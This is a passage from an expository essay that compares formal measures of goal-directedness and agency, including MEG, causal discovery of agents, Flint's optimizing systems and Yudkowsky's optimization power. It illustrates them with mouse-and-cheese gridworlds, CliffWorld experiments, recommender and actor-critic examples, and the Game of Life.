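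MEG matches only expected utility, but does so at every attainable level, and the utility function can have any form. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find the goal that best explains the behavior, whereas MEG measures how well a goal explains it. Gleave and Toyer point out that many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and that some of them imply different behavior in states the demonstrator never visited. This is a central difficulty in identifying the goal, but it matters less for MEG, because two utility functions that predict a policy equally well give the same score.

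Gleave and Toyer note that by 2022, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in relatively simple environments, while researchers had extended maximum entropy methods to simulated robot control. MacDermott and colleagues hope MEG can benefit from the same techniques, though they tested it only in a small gridworld.

### Four proved properties

Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by any number except zero leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse's expected log probability would be −0.13 with payoffs of ±1 and −0.018 with payoffs of ±2, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed. For the 80 percent mouse, doubling the payoffs would lower the expected log probability from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a random guess. MEG avoids this problem because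 it uses the best β for each utility function. When the utilities double, the best β halves and the predicted policy stays the same.

MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. If two of four actions are equally good, a system that always picks the first of them scores log 4 − log 2, or 0.69, out of a maximum of 1.39. The goal explains why the system avoids the two bad actions but not why it prefers one good action to the other. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and actions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task offers more opportunities to collect evidence. A raw score of 5 can therefore be close to the maximum in a short task and far below it in a long one.

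A system scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy policy is the uniform one, which predicts the system's actions no better than a uniform guess.

The fourth property concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a courier's actions affect whether a parcel arrives next week only through where the parcel is tonight. The theorem implies that the courier's MEG for tonight's location is at least as high as for next week's arrival. We can prove this by giving each location a utility equal to the expected utility of next week's result from that location. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the two functions have the same maximum entropy policies. Other utility functions over tonight's location might fit better.

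MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking arbitrarily far ahead. Their theorem applies only if the system affects the long-term outcome entirely through the intermediate variables, and the outcome doesn't depend on anything else the system responds to. The second condition fails for a driver who stays comfortable by opening the window on hot days and closing it on cold ones, because comfort also depends on the weather. If half the days are hot, the driver scores zero for the position of the window alone.

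### Why minimizers score as high as maximizers

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as the one that always gets it. This follows from scale invariance, because the multiplier can be −1. A policy that gets the lowest possible utility under U gets the highest possible under −U, and MEG is the same for both functions. In the algorithm, β is negative for such a policy.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. A mouse that misses the cheese every time is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that never misses. They suggest that an observer who would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed could multiply MEG by −1 whenever the policy earns less than a random one.

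Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result that explains why this ambiguity is hard to remove. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy. For any such pair, reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward, produces exactly the same policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both parts adds very little complexity. An observer can therefore say that the cheese-avoiding mouse dislikes cheese and is good at avoiding it, or that it likes cheese and is extremely bad at getting it. The first description sounds more sensible because people usually assume that agents are trying to succeed, but that assumption doesn't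 come from the behavior.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left square and the goal is the top right square, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They computed known-utility MEG for this reward, and unknown-utility MEG for a class of utility functions, defined over squares, that a small neural network could represent.

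The first experiment made policies worse by adding random moves. The parameter ε sets how much of the behavior is random. The table gives five of the nine results.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall close to zero, as they should, since a nearly random policy doesn't look goal-directed toward anything. Known-utility MEG is already surprisingly low at ε = 0.1. In the second experiment, an optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. If the two experiments otherwise used the same settings, a small amount of randomness removed more than nine-tenths of the score. MacDermott and colleagues don't explain this drop. The unknown-utility score at ε = 0.1 is still 26.1, so some other utility function predicts this policy far better than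 the actual reward does.

In the second experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the back column, and computed an optimal policy for each version. The ± figures show variation between runs started from different random networks.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
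| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Every policy here is optimal for its own reward, yet known-utility MEG falls by half or more as the goal region grows, although it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at the goal.

Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the optimal policy keeps heading for the few nearest goal squares, even when it could use others. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the policy's route better. The highest-scoring function is therefore narrower than the reward the policy was designed to maximize. An observer who took that function for the system's real goal would be wrong about the goal but right about how strongly goal-directed the behavior looks.

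In the first row, the search also fell short of the best score in the class, which is at least 37.8 if the neural network can represent the true reward. The search found only 34.3 on average.

### Trying hard and doing well

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures equate goal-directedness with performance. The slope formula supports this objection when the utility function is known, because MEG then depends only on expected utility and cannot distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability. The objection carries some weight because Everitt also co-wrote the MEG paper.

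Everitt and colleagues propose dividing a system's improvement over random behavior by the improvement it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with these capabilities − random return)

A score of 1 means full use of those capabilities, 0 means random performance and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated what the system can do.

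Researchers estimated language models' capabilities by testing them on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower, and could measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy tool. The researchers first recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. Then they simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 did worse than this simulated builder, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

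MEG can account for some limitations if the observer models them as part of the world. For example, a mouse that always follows its nose, which is right only 80 percent of the time, scores 0.19 if the model includes only the position of the cheese. It scores 0.69 if the model also includes the smell as the mouse's observation, because the mouse is then doing as well as any mouse could with that information. Poor planning is harder to model as part of the world. Everitt and colleagues deal with it by measuring planning capability, but this requires a task whose parts can be tested separately.

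### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use three variations on the mouse example to argue that the definition gives the wrong answers when a goal is unreachable or guaranteed. The zero-influence result rebuts much of this argument, but not all of it.

In one variation, the mouse wanders through a grid with no cheese in it. No move affects whether the mouse gets cheese, so every policy is optimal and scores zero on MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, because every policy is optimal, any agent counts as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But being optimal isn't enough to give a policy a high MEG. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They are right that the scores are equal, but a score of zero means the behavior provides no evidence of the goal.

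The more serious problem is that MEG can be low or zero even when a system has a goal. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze may well be looking for cheese, but it scores zero. Suppose the mouse in the three-square world goes to the cheese whenever it sees some. Its MEG is 0.069 if cheese appears in one trial out of ten, and 0.007 if cheese appears in one out of a hundred, even though the mouse is the same in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent. A tester would have to put cheese in the empty maze to find out whether the first mouse is looking for it.

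Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They concede that the zero-influence result may already deal with this case, and it does if staying put is the stone's only available action. But an observer might model the available actions as left, right and stay, because someone could pick the stone up and put it in another square. Only a move toward the cheese earns +1. Staying and moving away both earn −1, and the stone always stays. A perfect cheese-avoider would split its choices evenly between those two actions, so this model assigns probability 1/2 to the stone's behavior, compared with 1/3 for a random guess. The stone therefore scores log 3 − log 2, or 0.41, for avoiding cheese. This version of the stone is still a counterexample, and it shows that the list of actions must include only what the system itself can do.

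In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero-influence result applies depends on how one draws the model. They are right about the result as formally stated, which requires that no path of arrows lead from the mouse's decision to the variables that determine its utility. Someone might draw such a path, since moving left and moving right lead through different states. The score is zero either way, because the proof needs only that all policies have the same expected utility. The mouse could score above zero only if the observer also attributed to it preferences about the route or the time of arrival, which would be a different goal.

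Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for what the system can do. But in both cases the best the system can do is no better than random behavior, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

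## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

A mouse that searches an empty maze scores zero on MEG, so testing whether it is looking for cheese requires putting some in and watching what the mouse does. Kenton and colleagues base their whole definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. In a 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects.

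The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets its price to maximize profit, and it would choose another price if it learned that customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe, however, would not grow if the pipe were wider. The definition is behavioral, but it requires more evidence than the Bayesian test or MEG, both of which can score a system from its behavior in a single environment.

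### A mouse on ice

The main example is again a mouse in the middle of three squares, but this mouse can't see the cheese, and the floor is icy. The mouse chooses left or right (D). With probability *p* = 0.75 it lands on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. Its new position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so the causal graph is D → X → U.

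A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. Other values of *p* and *q* give other answers.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side (*p*) | Chance that cheese is on the right (*q*) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
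|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse switches sides, which makes it an agent. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would still go right.

Under the original conditions, these two mice both go right every time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. Going right is the only optimal policy, so both get the maximum MEG of 0.69 for getting the cheese. The Bayesian test, with the simple device mixture used earlier for the mouse, gives both a 0.5 probability of being an agent, no matter how long the record is. Moving the cheese immediately reveals the difference, even in the kind of small setting where Kenton and colleagues criticize the Bayesian test.

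### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph can't show that the mouse's habits depend on where the cheese tends to be. It has variables for the mouse's move and for whether the mouse gets the cheese, but none for the probability *q* or the mouse's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable that determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. They write mechanism variables with a tilde. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice (described by *p*), Ũ is the distribution of the cheese (described by *q*), and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

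The result is a mechanised structural causal model. In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Arrows between object-level variables, such as D → X, represent ordinary effects, and each mechanism variable has an arrow to the variable it controls. There can also be arrows between mechanism variables, which reveal an agent. Unlike object-level arrows, these can form a loop, because two players may each adapt their rule to the other's.

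The word "mechanism" may be misleading here. D̃ is the mouse's policy, and an experimenter can measure it by watching the mouse, without knowing whether its brain represents a goal or searches over plans.

Much research on causality assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, countries differ in how much of their land is mountainous, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. Decision rules violate this assumption because they change when the consequences of a decision change. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods relying on the assumption may fail on data from systems that contain agents, such as sociological data.

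### Interventions before and after the policy

Suppose the mouse enters the icy grid many times and can learn only from earlier visits. An experimenter intervenes on the mechanism Ũ by putting the cheese mostly on the left in every visit, waits until the mouse's behavior settles, and then records its new policy. The policy can take the intervention into account because the intervention comes before the mouse settles on a policy. Measuring the policy exactly would take infinitely many visits.

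An experimenter can also intervene on an object-level variable for a single visit, after the mouse has settled on going right. If the cheese is then on the left, the mouse still heads right and gets the cheese only when it slips, which happens a quarter of the time. This failure to adapt is no evidence about whether the mouse is an agent, because it had no way to know the cheese had moved.

The test works only if the system can learn that the effects of its actions have changed. A mouse that badly wants cheese but doesn't know about the change behaves just like a mouse with a fixed habit. A thermostat or a frozen policy can't adapt at all, so it counts as an agent only if the experimenter treats the process that produced it as part of the system.

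The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is consistent with causes preceding their effects, even though the mouse moves before it gets any cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a gambler who repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. The machine's odds affect the payout in round one, and that payout affects the gambler's policy in round two. If a modeler leaves out the choice and payout of round one, the path through them becomes a direct arrow from the odds to the later policy. The modeler then merges the odds of the two rounds into one variable and the policies into another.

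### The discovery algorithm

To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables by intervention, gives the possible cause two different values, and compares the resulting distributions of the possible effect. There is an arrow if some pair of values produces different distributions under some setting of the other variables. The icy gridworld has six variables, three of each kind, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

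To test for the arrow Ũ → D̃, the experimenter can hold *p* at 0.75 and compare the mouse's rule at *q* = 0.9 with its rule at *q* = 0.1. The mouse goes right in one case and left in the other, so the arrow exists. To test for X̃ → D̃, the experimenter can hold *q* at 0.9 and lower *p* from 0.75 to 0.25, and the mouse again switches direction. Training the mouse to go left changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so there are no arrows in the opposite direction.

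Detecting the arrow depends on which values of *p* and *q* are compared. Someone who compared only *q* = 0.9 with *q* = 0.6 would see the mouse go right both times and miss the arrow. At *p* = 0.5 the mouse lands on a random side whatever it chooses, so no change in *q* would give it a reason to switch.

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. To capture this difference, the algorithm marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

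- The rule Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else.
- The rule Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything else.

The experimenter stops a variable from having effects by changing the mechanisms of the variables it directly influences, so that they no longer depend on it. The system must be able to learn of this intervention too.

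The arrow Ũ → D̃ meets the first condition because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. To check the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, perhaps by carrying it to a random side. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is, so the arrow is terminal. To test X̃ → D̃, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese no longer adapts to how slippery the ice is, so this arrow is non-terminal.

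For every terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, the algorithm then labels W a utility and V a decision. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the icy gridworld, D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable. The output is a game graph, which researchers use to analyze what an agent has an incentive to influence.

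This graph shows what the mouse responds to, but not which outcome it prefers. A mouse that hates cheese would go left under the original conditions and switch to the right when *q* fell to 0.1, and its graph would have the same arrows and labels. The graph also doesn't show how well the mouse adapts. A mouse that improves its chances only slightly after each change may get the same labels as one that always makes the best choice.

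### What the theorems guarantee

Kenton and colleagues' main theorem states that, under five assumptions, the discovery and labeling steps together recover the true game graph, with no missing decisions and no false ones. The assumptions are:

- Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its own utilities. Such effects link all of its decisions and utilities together, and do not link them to another agent's.
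- Every agent makes the best possible response to whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets.
- An agent that faces several equally good decision rules always chooses among them in the same order of preference.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof that the procedure finds every decision uses most of these assumptions. If a decision affects a utility through a chain of other variables, the experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that one choice gives a utility of 1 and another gives 0. The agent picks the choice that gives 1. When the experimenter reverses the last rule in the chain, the agent switches, which reveals the arrow. The experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, which makes all decision rules equally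 good. The fixed order of preference keeps the agent from switching for no reason. Without that assumption, the agent could switch anyway, and the algorithm could then remove the terminal label and miss the decision.

The theorem rules out false decisions largely through its assumption about incoming terminal arrows. This assumption effectively means that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, which is close to the definition of an agent. The theorem therefore shows that if a system consists of ideal agents and things that aren't agents, experiments are enough to tell them apart, but it doesn't independently establish that whatever adapts is an agent. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough and the agent can adapt to the relevant changes, but it may also produce false positives.

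Kenton and colleagues give two cases where the first assumption fails. In one, a person and a robot share a utility, and the robot must infer the person's preferences from their actions. The procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. In the other, an agent's decision doesn't affect its own utility, but its decision rule can, by changing how another agent behaves. The procedure wrongly classifies that agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

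The other two theorems concern a third algorithm, which turns a game graph back into a mechanised graph. It draws an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule whenever that mechanism could matter for choosing the best rule. Under the same five assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back recovers the original. Recovering a mechanised graph after converting it to a game graph also requires that every mechanism with an incoming arrow have an incoming terminal one. Otherwise the conversion loses information, because a game graph cannot show that the mechanism of a chance or utility variable depends on something else.

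### A recommender that learns from its users

This loss of information matters for a proposed safety measure. A system that recommends content may push its users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021 Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, a recommendation can change the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. They concluded that the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions.

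Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that the diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. Developers often train the predictor on data from past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the predictor, and then the recommender's policy. A mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism of the user's later opinions, through the mechanism of the utility, to the decision rule. The recommender adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. If the predictions don't depend on such data, the path disappears, but the original diagram stays the same.

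The evidence for a goal is less direct here than for the mouse. If the developers stopped updating the predictor, the recommender would no longer respond to changes in how people form opinions. Kenton and colleagues cautiously conclude that researchers can trust this kind of incentive analysis only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

### One agent or two?

The same approach also applies to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximizing the predicted reward of its chosen action, and the critic as minimizing the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward.

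The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. That is plainly wrong for a system trained to earn reward. The discovery procedure shows that the actor's rule responds to the critic's, so the actor's choice is also a decision and the correct diagram has two agents. The actor adapts to changes in how actions affect the state only because the critic's output changes, so an experimenter who held the critic fixed would see no adaptation.

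Kenton and colleagues also suggested a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and shows one agent pursuing the actual reward, but they didn't prove that it was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the proof by showing that the coarse model predicts the same outcomes as the detailed one under every intervention that translates between them, and that in the coarse model the system's policy is always a best response for the actual reward. An observer can therefore accurately describe the same machine as one agent or two, depending on which variables the model includes.

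Any variable is an agent with respect to a constant utility function, since everything it might do is equally good. That description is always correct but predicts nothing, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if the mechanism of each of its parts stays the same however all the other mechanisms in the model change, including those of the environment. The proof assumes that the coarse model is a valid simplification of the detailed one and doesn't merge different observations that the group acts on.

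Groups can be more or less like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this method reduced the error by 89 percent when each country adopted the median vote, and by 95 percent under a more elaborate voting scheme. When a randomly selected citizen decided for each country, the method increased the error by 9 percent.

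### Reflexes, ants and the cost of experiments

When Kenton and colleagues summarized their paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Carey commented that the definition works well once someone has neatly divided the variables into object-level and mechanism variables. In a physical system, though, one would first have to decide what counts as a policy and what inside the system counts as representing its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a represented desire to save its queen. Carey thought these questions might have no objectively right answers, and that the definition is more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

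Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on dividing the variables, but replied that repeated games provide a natural division, as with the gambler. He argued that people would have evolved other reflexes in other surroundings, so a spinal reflex is the result of an "agentic decision by evolution", and he said the same of the ant. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without going through evolution, design or training again. He thought humans would qualify but ants probably would not, and described his ideas on this as half-developed.

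The reply is convincing for a mouse that visits the same grid a thousand times, but less so for decisions that a system faces only once, or for a person who changes plans halfway through a task after one surprise. If evolution counts as part of the system, many biological traits also become decisions, so whether a trait counts as a decision depends on how long a period the observer considers.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, accept this consequence and treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterward, and how wide a range of changes it can handle. One could also change what the system is supposed to achieve and see whether it adapts. These measures would distinguish the reflex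 from the person who has it, but the original algorithm only draws arrows and doesn't include them.

Another reader, Algon, asked how much computation the procedure would need. Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This counts only the pairs of variables, and in the worst case each pair must be tested under every combination of settings for the rest. With only 20 binary variables, this comes to nearly 100 million comparisons. Faster methods exist under extra assumptions, and Kenton suggested merging variables when the procedure needs too much computation. He expected that merging could change the number of agents found but would rarely hide their presence altogether, though he had no results to support this. Everitt considered practical algorithms almost irrelevant because he saw the work's main value as clarifying concepts.

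MacDermott and colleagues, again including Everitt, wanted a measure that people could compute in practice. In the MEG paper, they criticize the causal definition for treating agency as all-or-nothing when it comes in degrees, and for requiring the goal to already be a variable in the model. MEG instead adds a hypothetical utility to an ordinary causal model. MacDermott and colleagues also consider the label "mechanism" arbitrary.

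But MacDermott and colleagues concede that the causal definition has an advantage where conditions change. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations a system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behavior well only because it coincides with the real one, as "reach something red" does when every door is red. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions might separate real goals from coincidental ones, but leave this to future work.

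## Optimization as robust convergence to a target set

MEG and the causal definition both start from a model in which someone has already separated an agent's decisions from the world they affect. That separation can be hard to make in a physical system, as Carey's questions about reflexes and ants showed. Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* doesn't require it, because Flint treats the mouse, the floor and the cheese as one physical system and considers only how the whole system changes over time.

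A configuration is one complete arrangement of the system's parts, and the configuration space is the set of all such arrangements. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward a small target configuration set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues toward that set if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a crew of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

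This is a behavioral definition, close to the cybernetic account that Tugby discusses.

### A program that recovers from tampering

Flint's main example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. The program minimizes (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. It starts with the estimate *x* = 1, computes the slope 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves a small distance downhill:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

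The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004. After about 1,300 steps, the slope is nearly zero and the program stops at 1.41421356. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 10 halfway through, the next two steps give 6.08 and 5.23, and the program still converges to the same answer. Overwriting a variable that a program is using usually makes the program crash or give a wrong result.

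Some first estimates don't lead to the right answer, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. A start at 0 stays there because the slope is also zero at 0, and a start at −1 leads to −1.414. From a start above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last until the program crashes. Any start between 0 and 15 leads to the right answer. These failures don't contradict the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge and that a system pushed over it "dies".

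Flint insists that a configuration is a state of the physical computer, not just a value of *x*. The target set contains every state in which the memory cells for the estimate hold the right number. A model of *x* alone would describe an inert number and leave out whatever does the optimizing.

### Six configurations

In the three-square world, the mouse can be in any of three squares and the cheese in either of two, which makes six configurations. In two of them the mouse is with the cheese. Suppose the mouse now makes many moves, one square at a time, and can see the cheese from anywhere.

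| Mouse | Where it ends up | Size of target set | If someone moves the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | With the cheese | 2 of 6 | Follows it |
| Always goes right | In the right-hand square | 2 of 6 | Stays where it is |
| Always avoids the cheese | At the opposite end from the cheese | 2 of 6 | Crosses to the other end |
| Moves at random | Nowhere in particular | None | Keeps wandering |

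The first three mice each belong to an optimizing system, and these systems have different target sets. The observer doesn't have to propose a goal beforehand, because the target is whatever the system converges to. So the mouse that always goes right easily qualifies, even though it scores zero on MEG for getting the cheese and isn't an agent under the causal definition.

The definition also ignores how directly a system reaches its target. A mouse that wanders at random but stops to eat when it bumps into the cheese converges on the same two configurations as the mouse that heads straight there, though from the middle square it takes three moves on average instead of one. If someone carries the wandering mouse away, the system still reliably returns to the target set.

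Flint's disturbances change where things are but leave the rules of the mouse's world the same, so a frozen policy can pass. Kenton and colleagues instead change what the mouse's actions do and then give it time to learn.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

One of the three ways Flint grades optimizing systems is by robustness, which covers the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb disturbances and how large those disturbances can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier stops it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous range between these cases, with no sharp line where optimization begins.

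Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A robot and the vase it is moving divide clearly, but a tree doesn't. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set and leave it equally good at optimizing. Altering a few memory registers could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will move the bottom of a valley. Retargetability comes closest to the mechanistic sense of goal-directedness, because a system is easiest to redirect with a tiny change if it stores its goal in one place.

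The essay gives no units for these gradings. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar worked on more exact versions in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines the next state of the grid from the present one. Nothing in it marks off an agent from its environment, so Krakovna and Kumar choose a pattern of live cells, *p*, and place it in various contexts, which are arrangements of the cells around it. They define robustness as follows:

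*p* is robust for a property *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the grid eventually has property *P*.

For example, an "eater" is a pattern that can absorb gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. If the only other things on the board are gliders heading toward the eater, the board always ends up empty except for the eater. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this kind of guarantee holds. A context can include a glider that will hit the pattern a hundred steps later, so a disturbance doesn't require intervention from outside the system.

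A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if a small change to it can make it robust for any one of them in the same set of contexts. Rotating a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid. Changing the input of a Turing machine built in the grid makes it compute a different output. But any context that alters the input will also divert the machine from its original target. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict for this reason, though they leave the extent of the tradeoff open.

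They also had to withdraw the empty board as an example of an optimizing system. They had included it because small groups of cells placed on it die out, but then realized that such groups also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify.

### How improbable is the outcome?

Flint contrasts robustness with an older way of measuring optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an agent's preferences and counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one:

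optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. For the mouse, two of the six configurations are at least as good as being with the cheese, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If we instead compare with one random move from the middle square, which succeeds half the time, the score is 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the choice of comparison explicit by including a default distribution, which represents what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

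The calculation uses only the outcome, so a mouse that moves at random and happens to reach the cheese scores as high as one that reaches it every time. An observer using Flint's definition could tell them apart by moving the cheese and seeing which mouse follows it.

Yudkowsky regards a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence of an optimizer, because it would be so surprising without one. A commenter objected that this resembles a familiar mistake about p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The commenter is right, and the remedy is to compare how probable the actual outcome is under each hypothesis, as Orseau and colleagues do.

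Yudkowsky's explanation of when the intentional stance is worth taking is also close to Flint's idea. In his account, a description in terms of goals works better than a mechanical one when disturbances make a system's intermediate steps unpredictable but leave a narrow final outcome predictable. His criterion, however, depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human mechanically and might never need to mention goals.

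### A bottle cap and a liver

Daniel Filan raised two problem cases for definitions based on improbable outcomes. The first is the bottle cap mentioned earlier. If a room has 1,000 times the volume of a bottle, a molecule placed at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the bottle. Ten molecules in the bottle would therefore score about 100 bits, and a real bottle of water holds more than 10²⁴ molecules. Yudkowsky can reply that his essay allows talk of optimization only where no better description makes it unnecessary, and "a rigid lid" is a better description of the cap.

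Flint excludes the bottle cap without comparing descriptions. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. If someone moves a molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back. But a sealed container that evaporates water from anywhere inside it and condenses it in the center would qualify. Flint accepted this in a reply to a reader and added that such a container has nothing resembling agency.

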